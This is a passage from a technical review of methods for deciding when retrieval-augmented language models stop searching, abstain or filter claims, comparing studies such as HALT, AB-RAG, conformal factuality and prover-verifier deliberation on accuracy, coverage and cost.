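| 2Wiki | Generated | 18.2 | 18.5 | 5.52 | 4.56 |
| HotpotQA | Gold | 30.6 | 29.7 | 5.71 | 3.15 |
| HotpotQA | Generated | 30.6 | 30.5 | 5.71 | 4.69 |
| Musique | Gold | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.56 | 4.47 |
| Musique | Generated | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.52 | 5.40 |

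Roh and Han tested whether they could rule out a loss of more than 2 points in exact match. They ruled it out in every case except HotpotQA with gold claims, where the 95% confidence interval included losses of up to 2.6 points. The test is weak on Musique, because the score of a system that answers only 8% of questions correctly can't fall much.

Stopping every search after five rounds did slightly better than HALT with generated claims, the deployable variant, on all three datasets. The fixed limit gave an exact match of 18.7% on 2Wiki, 30.9% on HotpotQA and 7.6% on Musique. HALT used 0.3 to 0.4 fewer rounds on 2Wiki and HotpotQA and 0.4 more on Musique. But *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that fixed limits caused a sharp drop in answer quality, while predicting the quality of the answer so far gave a smoother tradeoff.

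HALT had fewer rounds to cut with a 7-billion-parameter agent, because this agent stopped on its own on almost every question. With gold claims, HALT cut only 6 to 9% of its rounds. The agent's more serious problem was stopping too soon. When it stopped, at least one claim had no match on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2Wiki questions and 79% of Musique questions.

Roh and Han made the agent keep searching on those questions until every claim had a match or the agent reached eight rounds. With generated claims, this raised exact match over all questions by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2Wiki and 3.6 on Musique. For agents that already stop on their own, this may be the better use of HALT, though it adds searches instead of saving them. The study tested no agent larger than 7 billion parameters.

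### Why HALT uses more tokens but less time

On 100 HotpotQA questions with the smaller agent, the full search took an average of 47.40 seconds per question. HALT cut this by 35% to 30.94 seconds with gold claims, and by 14% to 40.62 seconds with generated claims, the deployable variant. The verifier took about two seconds in each case. The full search averaged 5.80 rounds at about eight seconds each, so a fixed limit of five rounds would have saved roughly 6.5 seconds, nearly as much as the 6.8 seconds HALT saved with generated claims.

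Roh and Han counted between 4,993 and 8,503 more tokens per question for HALT than for the full search, depending on the question set and the variant. For HotpotQA with gold claims, the verifier checked 8.6 claim-sentence pairs per question. It processed each prompt of about 198 tokens three times, once for each possible label, for a total of about 5,100 tokens per question. Skipping rounds saved only 98 generated tokens.

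HALT still finished sooner because the verifier only processes input, which is much faster than generating text. The verifier handles several prompts at once and takes about 0.12 seconds per pair. The agent has to generate text in three calls per round, and each call processes the whole prompt again.

The token count compares everything the verifier reads with only the text that the agent would have written, leaving out those repeated prompts. On HotpotQA with gold claims, the net increase in tokens would be zero if each avoided prompt averaged about 650 tokens. With generated claims, which avoid fewer rounds, the average would have to be about 2,100. The true increase is therefore smaller than the published one, and with gold claims there may be none.

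The time saved also depends on the server. A server that kept the processed prompt between calls would finish each round faster, so skipping a round would save less time. A customer who pays per token could pay more for the generated variant even though it is faster.

### AB-RAG: confidence with a fixed budget

Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, bases stopping mainly on the model's own confidence and trains no verifier. The system answers from five passages and stops if its confidence is at least 0.6. Otherwise it adds five passages and answers again, up to a budget of three rounds. The confidence score combines three signals:

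confidence = 0.7·S₁ + 0.05·S₂ + 0.25·S₃

S₁ is the average probability of the answer's tokens or, if the provider hides those probabilities, the share of three samples that agree. S₂ measures how similar the answer is in meaning to the passages. S₃ is the variance of the relevance scores that a ranking model gives the passages. It is high when the ranking model clearly separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

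When S₁ comes from three samples, it alone determines whether the system stops early. If two of the three agree, S₁ contributes 0.47 and the other signals can add at most 0.11, so under this formula the system stops early only when all three agree. A few published confidence values are higher than the formula allows, so some runs may have used other weights.

The table gives results for 200 questions per row. The fixed system answers once from ten passages.

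| Model and questions | Exact match, fixed | Exact match, AB-RAG | Rounds | AUROC, combined | AUROC, S₁ alone | Exact match, confidence of 0.6 or more | Exact match, below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, HotpotQA | 34.5 | 34.5 | 1.09 | 0.600 | 0.607 | 34.7 (199 answers) | 0 (1 answer) |
| Llama-3B, HotpotQA | 39.5 | 45.0 | 1.90 | 0.644 | 0.651 | 51.6 (155) | 22.2 (45) |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 32.5 | 33.0 | 1.36 | 0.682 | 0.769 | 36.5 (181) | 0 (19) |
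| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 35.5 | 40.0 | 1.81 | 0.733 | 0.776 | 57.6 (139) | 0 (61) |

Confidence tracked correctness only moderately, and S₁ alone had a higher AUROC than the combination in every row. With Claude Haiku, S₂ was worse than guessing: its AUROC was 0.35 on HotpotQA and 0.37 on TriviaQA. Kamthan attributes this to comparing an answer of a few words with a long passage.

The clean split for Claude Haiku may be partly due to how its answers are worded. Exact match counts "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong if the reference answer is "Wichita". Longer answers probably also vary more between samples, which would lower S₁. A correct but longer answer could then get a low confidence score and also count as wrong.

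AB-RAG didn't save money in these tests. With Claude Haiku, 200 questions cost about $0.86 using the fixed system, while AB-RAG cost $0.96 on HotpotQA and $1.42 on TriviaQA. The budget does limit each question to nine model calls.

AB-RAG never abstains either. When the budget runs out, it returns its latest answer, however low the confidence. The last two columns show what abstaining would have achieved. On TriviaQA, withholding the 61 low-confidence answers would have raised accuracy from 40.0% on all questions to 57.6% on the 70% still answered.

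### When the search should end without an answer

A stopping rule can leave average accuracy almost unchanged and still stop on many wrong answers. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) trained a small model to decide when Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter search agent, should stop searching. Over 800 questions, this cut retrieval calls by 3.7% and lowered exact match by 0.6 points. These figures don't include the computation used by the stopping model.

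The stopping model ended 69 searches early. In 42 of them, the agent already had enough evidence to produce the right answer, but in the other 27 it did not. Only six questions went from right to wrong overall, partly because some of the full searches would also have ended in a wrong answer. The study measured both the savings and the risk of stopping, but the system could not decline to answer.

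HALT's main experiments also measured stopping rather than abstention, since the agent answers even if some claims never find a match. A pilot gives a rough idea of how HALT would work for abstention. When Roh and Han had the agent search all of Wikipedia instead of a small set of passages for each question, exact match on HotpotQA fell to 10.9%. HALT matched every claim on only 6.4% of questions, but exact match on those was 39.1%. A system that answered only those questions would give 64 answers per 1,000 questions, about 25 of them right, and withhold about 86 right answers. The pilot also used gold claims, so generated claims would probably do worse.

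More searching can make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no definite answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. As OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed more searches, its accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, but its rate of correct abstention kept falling.

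Training an agent to search can also make it less likely to say that it doesn't know. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of questions to which the model replied "I don't know" fell from 19% to 4%. When they added a reward for that reply, a smaller model gave up too readily. They got better results by rewarding the reply only when several attempts at a question had all failed, and by mostly withholding the reward until accuracy had stopped improving.

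A system can also let the agent decide when to stop searching and filter the answer afterwards. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, did this with GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, removing poorly supported claims from the models' answers. The filter doesn't change the number of searches, so the study measures abstention rather than savings from stopping early. With a target of 95% of responses fully supported, only 17 to 60% of questions still had any answer left, depending on the model and question set. Of those answers, 89 to 96% were fully supported. The target counts an empty response as fully supported, so a system can meet it partly by withholding answers.

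## Checking a long answer claim by claim

Filters like Rehman and Yeh's remove individual claims because giving or withholding a long answer as a whole is too coarse a choice. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. A system that released only flawless biographies would withhold almost two thirds of its output, even though a flawed biography would typically contain 18 or 19 right claims.

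Treating the claims as independent is a reasonable approximation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, studied biographies written by GPT-4o and found that an error made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong, with no lasting effect. When they put a false fact in the opening sentence and let the model continue, 91.2% of the later facts were right, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. A checker that removes one wrong claim therefore seldom has to discard everything after it. However, the share of facts that were right fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it knew well.

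A claim-level check splits the answer into short statements, finds evidence for each one and scores how well the evidence supports it. The system then keeps the claim, drops it or flags it as unverified. Chow's rule applies to each claim instead of to the whole answer. Flagging a claim preserves more information than dropping it, but relies on the reader to treat the claim with caution.

Splitting an answer into claims can remove context that a claim needs. "Taylor Hackford directed the film" can't be checked until a model rewrites it to name the film. After the check, another model call usually turns the remaining claims back into prose.

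### How the cost grows with length

The table counts the calls and searches for four methods, leaving out the final rewriting call.

| Method | Model calls, 20 claims | Searches, 20 claims | Model calls, 60 claims | Searches, 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five searches per claim | 161 | 100 | 481 | 300 |
| One Wikipedia page, then a search if needed | 31 | 5 | 91 | 15 |
| Small checker with five retrieved documents | 1, plus 100 small-model passes | 0 | 1, plus 300 small-model passes | 0 |
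| Comparison with five new samples | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Each method uses one call to split the answer into claims. The first then uses eight calls per claim: one to rewrite it, one to judge its relevance, five to write search queries and one to reach a verdict. The second compares every claim with the same Wikipedia page. The count for this method assumes that a quarter of the claims lack support on that page, and that each of those needs two more calls and one search. The third reuses documents the system has already retrieved.

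The last method draws five new answers and uses one call per new answer to check which of the original claims reappear. The number of calls stays constant as the original answer grows, but each call reads and writes more text. This is a form of self-consistency and adds no outside evidence.

The first method's 100 searches cost 10 cents at $1 per 1,000 searches, the price in the earlier web-search example. Claims can be checked in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow as fast as the cost.

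### From search-based rating to small checkers

The first method in the table is SAFE, which researchers introduced in 2024 to rate the factuality of long answers. An older method, FActScore, compares each fact with a single Wikipedia page, so it marks a true fact as unsupported if the page omits it. SAFE searches Google instead. Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with their own, BAFE, the second in the table, on 786 facts that three people had checked with full internet access.

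| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and its search snippets sometimes lacked context that a full Wikipedia page provides. Its figure of 28.7 minutes is the time without parallel processing. But half a dollar per answer is still a lot for a chatbot, although it may be acceptable for a report that someone would otherwise check by hand.

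Biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a model with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy in comparing claims with documents, at a four-hundredth of the cost.

The small model's gain came largely from its training examples. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences together, then wrote versions with one of the two missing, so the model had to learn to notice when part of the evidence was absent. The model also worked well on whole sentences, without a separate step to split them into facts. One example sentence about airlines contains four facts, so checking it whole takes one pass instead of four. But when only one of those facts is wrong, a system that checks whole sentences has to drop or flag all four.

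Having a small checker explain its verdict takes up much of the time saved by using a small model. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes small checkers that reason about each sentence and cost a third to a sixth as much as the best closed models. With long documents and long claims, they took 34 to 38 seconds per case, compared with about 50 for the large models.

Giving the verifier less evidence can also save work. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 on claims about 195 short videos. The system added one piece of evidence at a time until the model judged the evidence sufficient, and abstained if there was none left to add. It used 4.5 pieces on average and scored 0.510 on macro-F1, a measure that weights each type of verdict equally, while a verifier given 27.7 pieces scored 0.518. But the model first had to read every piece to rank them, so the total saving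 is smaller than the drop from 27.7 pieces to 4.5.

### How conformal factuality sets its threshold

A support score still needs a threshold for deciding which claims to keep. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that every remaining claim is correct in a chosen share of answers. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit the error rate on new cases of the same kind.

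For each labelled answer, the method finds the highest score given to any wrong claim. Keeping only claims that score above it would have removed every error from that answer. Suppose these scores for nine labelled answers, in order, are 0 (for an answer with no errors), 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, the method multiplies 0.8 by one more than the number of answers, which gives 8, and takes the eighth score. The system then keeps only claims that score above 0.66.

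This works because the highest score given to a wrong claim in a new answer is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among the other nine. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest. A 90% target would raise the threshold to 0.90. For a 95% target, the calculation gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine scores, so the system has to drop every claim, which still meets the target.

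Longer answers tend to need a stricter threshold because they contain more claims, so there are more chances for a wrong one to score highly. A single such claim determines the answer's place in the list.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims in its answers by hand. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five new samples, then filtered out the low-scoring claims. On biographies, the filter kept about half of the claims and raised the share of answers with no wrong claims from less than a third to about 80%. On Natural Questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points. On competition mathematics, removing about a tenth gave a similar gain.

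The filter sometimes left nothing useful. It replaced a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera with a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. In a mathematics problem with three terms to add, it removed a wrong step and the wrong total, leaving a correct but unfinished sum.

Like the guarantee in *LEC*, this one holds only on average over possible labelled sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation came from testing on only 25 answers.

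### The price of a stricter target

The table gives Rehman and Yeh's results for GPT-6 Luna at several targets, which show how quickly answers disappear. An answer counts as fully supported if the retrieved evidence supports every claim left in it.

| Target | Natural Questions: answers left | Natural Questions: fully supported, of those left | TriviaQA: answers left | TriviaQA: fully supported, of those left |
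|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 74% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, the 80% target cuts the number of flawed answers per 100 questions from 35 to about 17, while fully supported ones fall only from 65 to 62. Raising the target to 90% removes another 9 or 10 flawed answers but also about 18 supported ones. If a flawed answer carries a penalty of 5 and an empty one a penalty of 1, the total penalty per 100 questions is about 173 without a filter, 108 at the 80% target, 88 at 90% and 92 at 95%. These totals don't count the useful detail lost from answers that are only partly filtered.

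The 95% target is so strict partly because Rehman and Yeh set each threshold on only 30 labelled answers. Since 0.95 × 31 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores, and one unusual answer can determine it. Their score is also crude. It multiplies a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, so a wrong claim about the right topic can score well. The score needs no extra calls to a language model, but a better one might keep more answers at the same target.

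Rehman and Yeh found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B in an earlier paper, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Stricter targets left fewer claims in every setting, and in some settings they left many answers empty.

### Small scorers against large ones

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models make better scorers. They gave the answering model reference text known to contain what it needed, so retrieval errors didn't affect the results. GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims and labelled each one. The tasks were biographies, competition mathematics and Natural Questions.

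One study compared language models that rate each claim with much smaller entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another. On biographies, an entailment model that read the whole reference at once matched or beat the language models. Larger language models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. Across three tasks, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers as well as one with 32 billion. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no helped, as did averaging several replies, but step-by-step reasoning didn't help consistently.

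The next table gives their estimates of the floating-point operations needed to process 2,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from those estimates.

| Scorer | Active parameters | Operations | Multiple of DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, entailment | 184 million | 0.49 trillion | 1 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 356 million | 1.6 trillion | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 14.4 trillion | 29 |
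| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 32.8 trillion | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 150 trillion | 306 |

Chen, Chen and colleagues describe DeBERTa as over 100 times more efficient than gpt-oss-20b, but these estimates give a factor of 29. In several experiments they averaged five replies from the larger model, which would raise the factor to about 90 to 150, depending on whether the server reuses the processed prompt.

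The guarantee failed when the labelled claims came from a different source. With a threshold set on claims written by GPT-4, answers from Qwen3-4B fell below the target rate, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also lowered the results below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

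### A cheap commercial checker with different errors

Companies also sell tools that check whether evidence supports a claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares TypeSafe's Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 human-labeled claims, 297 supported and 198 unsupported. Jev returns a verdict and a probability without writing text. Do Rosario and Atef work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells retrieval systems. They calculated costs from list prices and measured token counts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

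| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Price per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

At these prices, checking 20 claims costs about a tenth of a cent with Jev and 18 cents with Astra at low effort. Their accuracies are almost the same, but Jev accepts more unsupported claims. The published counts imply that Astra rejected about 27% of the supported claims, compared with 18% for Jev, so Astra was stricter but no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

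The better checker depends on how often the answering model is wrong. If 50 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the error rates stay the same, Astra would catch four or five more of them. It would also reject about 80 more supported claims and cost $8.88 more. Astra therefore seems a poor choice for a system that drops every rejected claim, though it could make sense if one wrong claim does serious harm.

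### More roles or a larger model

Once a system has the evidence, a developer can use more computation to judge it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares three ways of doing this on 300 claims from professional fact-checks. For each claim, every system read the same passages and couldn't search for more. The passages included the fact-checkers' own evidence and others written for different claims.

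The baseline was one reading by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The alternatives were a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, a vote of five readings with the passages in different orders, and a hearing with several roles. In the hearing, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and code checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges each quotation without seeing which side it was meant to support. Code derives the verdict, or abstains if no quotation passes.

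The verdict on a claim could be supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. In the table, a claim counts as decided if it received any of the first three. The wrong decisions are calculated from the published counts.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Claims decided | Wrong decisions | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model, one reading | 186 | 203 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
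| 27B model, one reading | 156 | 146 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
| 9B model, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Hearing, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Hearing, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 31 | 17,449 | 176 |

The vote produced 10 more correct verdicts but used about five times as many tokens. Using the hearing's verdict when it reached one, and the single 9B reading otherwise, produced 195 correct verdicts and used about 21,000 tokens. The extra roles therefore did no better than asking the same model five times.

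The 27B model had fewer correct verdicts than the 9B model mainly because it more often judged the evidence insufficient to decide. For example, one claim named two men who received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the prison sentences but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B model judged the information insufficient. The judging prompt came from earlier work with the 9B model, so a different prompt might have changed the result.

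This caution can be an advantage in selective answering. With a penalty of 5 for each wrong decision and 1 for each undecided claim, the total penalty over the 300 claims is 347 for one reading by the 9B model, 333 for the vote and 314 for the 9B hearing. It is 294 for the 27B model, slightly less than the 300 for deciding nothing. This order is nearly the reverse of the ranking by correct verdicts, because that ranking also counts correct verdicts of "not enough information".

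The study then removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model decided 21. The 9B hearing decided 38, or 25 with the larger auditor. The 9B hearing refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals with an unrelated quotation about a prank website called React 365. The code accepted the quotation because it was genuine. Most of the decisions matched the fact-checkers' verdicts, either because a passage happened to be relevant or because the model had learned the answer in training. But a system that requires a quotation can still give a verdict that the quotation doesn't support.

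### When splitting makes the decision worse

Splitting an answer helps when a system can keep some parts and drop others, but it is riskier when the parts have to be combined into a single verdict. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using scientific claims from SciFact and yes, no or maybe questions based on biomedical abstracts from PubMedQA. Six language models split each input into conditions, and a DeBERTa model checked the conditions against the evidence. The system then withheld its least confident verdicts.

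On SciFact, withholding 20% of the verdicts cut the error rate from about 60% to 50%. On PubMedQA, it raised the error rate for all six models by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. The PubMedQA result contradicts the paper's general conclusion that abstaining at moderate coverage substantially reduces errors.

The SciFact gain is also hard to interpret. A version that always replied "not enough information" got every claim right, and a version that never abstained got every claim wrong. The sample probably contained only claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information", so it couldn't show whether the system can tell supported claims from refuted ones.

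Checking each PubMedQA question whole, instead of splitting it into conditions, lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 66% to 47% for both GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large. The rules for combining the conditions are a likely reason. The system answers "no" if the evidence appears to contradict any essential condition. If each of four conditions has an independent 10% chance of a false contradiction, the system wrongly answers "no" 34% of the time. It takes its confidence from the condition with the clearest evidence, so one strong but mistaken match can make the whole verdict look certain.

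## A second model that cross-examines the answer

Many hard science and mathematics questions require reasoning and can't be settled with a retrieved document. A second model can still question the answering model about its reasoning and judge whether the replies are sound.

Sedoc and colleagues tested a form of cross-examination called prover-verifier deliberation. The answering model, or prover, picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five sub-claims and a short explanation. The verifier has no documents and no answer key. It accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest sub-claim. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. The verifier gets up to 12 turns, and running out of turns counts as a rejection. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

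The design comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. If a false claim has at most a one-half chance of passing each round, its chance of passing ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. Sedoc and colleagues don't claim this guarantee for language models, and further rounds of questions won't give a model a fact it lacked at the start.

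### One dialogue, four calls

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to design a kit that quickly detects a retrovirus during an outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prover, chose option D, which was to sequence the virus's cDNA (a DNA copy of its RNA) and develop a real-time PCR test. One of its five sub-claims was that a laboratory must copy the RNA into cDNA before sequencing.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model acting as verifier, challenged that sub-claim because modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet conceded the point but kept its answer, now arguing only that cDNA sequencing is the standard, validated method for clinical kits. Haiku accepted this argument, and D was the correct answer.

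The dialogue took four calls: Sonnet's answer, Haiku's challenge, Sonnet's reply and Haiku's acceptance. It would have taken two if Haiku had accepted the answer at once. The system counts only a change of option as a revision, so it reported this answer as unrevised even though Sonnet had withdrawn a false sub-claim.

### Deliberation against eight samples

In the main test, Sonnet 4.6 answered GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A stricter prompt included instructions for Haiku to challenge by default, and at least once before accepting. For self-consistency, Sonnet answered each question eight times, and the system reported an answer only if all eight matched.

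The counts of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column adds up the penalties, which are 5 for each wrong answer and 1 for each abstention, as in earlier examples. Abstaining on every question would give a total penalty of 198.

| Method | Calls | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
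| Both roles in a single call to Sonnet | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 104 | 20 | 174 |
| Deliberation with Haiku | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 128 | 24 | 166 |
| Deliberation with Haiku, stricter prompt | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 116 | 13 | 134 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 130 | 12 | 116 |
| Debate among three copies of Sonnet | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 162 | 27 | 144 |

These figures give little support to Sedoc and colleagues' conclusion that deliberation matches the quality of eight-sample self-consistency at a fraction of the cost. With the standard prompt, deliberation used less than half as many calls as self-consistency but gave twice as many wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones. With the stricter prompt, its selective accuracy was close to that of self-consistency, but it answered fewer questions and saved only two calls.

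The saving in money is probably larger than the saving in calls, because half of the calls in a dialogue go to Haiku, which is cheaper. The stricter version makes about three calls to Sonnet per question, compared with eight for self-consistency. But the models have to reread the growing dialogue at every turn, and the turns can't run in parallel. A fairer test would compare deliberation with self-consistency using three or four samples, but the paper reports results only for eight.

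The results also vary a lot between runs. In another set of results on the same 198 questions, in the paper's appendix, standard deliberation reached 93.5% selective accuracy at 55% coverage. A version labelled "self-play", presumably with separate calls to Sonnet for the two roles, did better, with 94.4% selective accuracy at 63% coverage, so it is unclear how much the second model contributes.

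For other answering models, the self-consistency figures come from runs with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the deliberation figures come from runs with standard settings. With GPT-5.4, self-consistency reached 97.2% selective accuracy at 90% coverage, and deliberation reached 97.6% at 43%. This is weak evidence for comparing the methods, because GPT-5.4's accuracy on all questions was 94.9% with extended thinking and 77.8% with standard settings. The comparison is somewhat fairer for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose overall accuracy was about 94% with both settings. Both methods reached 97.3% selective accuracy with that model, self-consistency at 94% coverage and deliberation at 57%.

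### What the verifier adds when the samples already agree

Sedoc and colleagues also compared which questions each method selected, using Sonnet's eight samples and the stricter verifier. In the table, "refuses" includes cases where the prover changed its answer. The last two columns differ because the prover's answer was not always the most common one among the samples.

| | Questions | Sampled answer right | Prover's answer right |
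|---|---|---|---|
| Samples agree, verifier accepts | 107 | 103 | 103 |
| Samples agree, verifier refuses | 35 | 27 | 22 |
| Samples disagree, verifier accepts | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| Samples disagree, verifier refuses | 34 | 19 | 20 |

Even when all samples agreed, the verifier helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It refused 8 of the 12 wrong answers and only 27 of the 130 right ones. But because right answers were much more common, most of its refusals were mistakes. Withholding these 35 answers avoids 8 errors and loses 27 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than 27/8, or about 3.4, times as much harm as a right answer does good.

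Under Chow's rule, withholding these answers lowers the total penalty if the penalty for an error is more than 35/8, or about 4.4, times the penalty for an abstention. With the usual penalties of 5 for an error and 1 for an abstention, the total falls from 40 to 35. To find these answers, the system has to run the stricter check on all 142 questions where the samples agreed. At six calls per question, that takes about 850 calls, or more than 100 for each error avoided.

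The verifier's approval is a weak reason to release an answer when the samples disagree. Releasing the answers to the 22 questions in the third row would add 13 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### When the verifier knows too little

A verifier can spot a broken step in a derivation without knowing the answer, but it needs to know something about the subject to question a false fact. Sedoc and colleagues use this distinction to explain why results differ between fields. With GPT-5.4 as prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, every chemistry answer the verifier accepted was right. They attribute this to the verifier catching errors in multi-step derivations. However, it accepted only 15 of the 93 chemistry answers, and 42 of the 78 it refused were also right. A verifier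 that refuses most chemistry answers would produce much the same result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was usually right as the prover, so false rejects withheld many correct answers. With the small model Flash-Lite as verifier, the system withheld 86 answers, 78 of them right. With GPT-5.5-pro, it withheld 50, of which 40 were right, and selective accuracy stayed at 97.3%. The GPT-5.5-pro version averaged 29 calls per question, up from about 4. Some of the improvement may come from retries, because this version allowed up to six attempts to get an answer accepted.

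The method did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Prover | Verifier | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

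Accepted answers were right 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest with the weakest pair, but 27.9 points more often with the strongest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could ask useful questions only about subjects it partly recognised. It challenged answers on those subjects and accepted the ones it couldn't evaluate, which tended to be on the hardest questions.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The prover also changed from row to row, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier. The reversal may be partly due to chance. The strongest pair answered 513 questions, and if the weakest pair answered as many, a gap of 7 points in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The result is better evidence that Haiku's verdicts were useless on these questions than that they were misleading.

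Measuring the gap requires knowing which answers were right, although Sedoc and colleagues describe its collapse as a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. An operator would therefore need questions with known answers from the same field to find out whether a verifier is competent there. Competence can also vary by subject. With the strongest pair, 76.7% of accepted mathematics answers were right, compared with 27.6% of the rest. In engineering, 31.2% of accepted answers were right, compared with 55.6% of the rest, though there were only 25 engineering questions.

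Even with the strongest pair of models, 41% of the accepted answers were wrong. At the usual penalties of 5 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, a system would do better to abstain on all of these questions than to release those answers.

How well a verifier works depends on the model it checks as well as on its own general ability. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models get stronger, they become worse at verifying their own answers and better at verifying those of other model families. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that how well a verifier recognises right answers depends on how hard the problem is, while how easily it detects wrong ones depends on how able the answering model is. A verifier that works well with one answering model may therefore need retesting when an operator upgrades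 that model.

Asking a small verifier for an explicit verdict may also be a poor way to use it. Gorbett and Jana found that, on grade-school mathematics, the second model's verdict on whether an answer was correct was much less informative than the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens.

### Spending the same computation on samples

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared verification with self-consistency at equal computation. Their task was to choose the best of several solutions, so the system never abstained. They measured cost in units of one written solution. For S solutions with V verifications each, it is

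cost = S(1 + λV)

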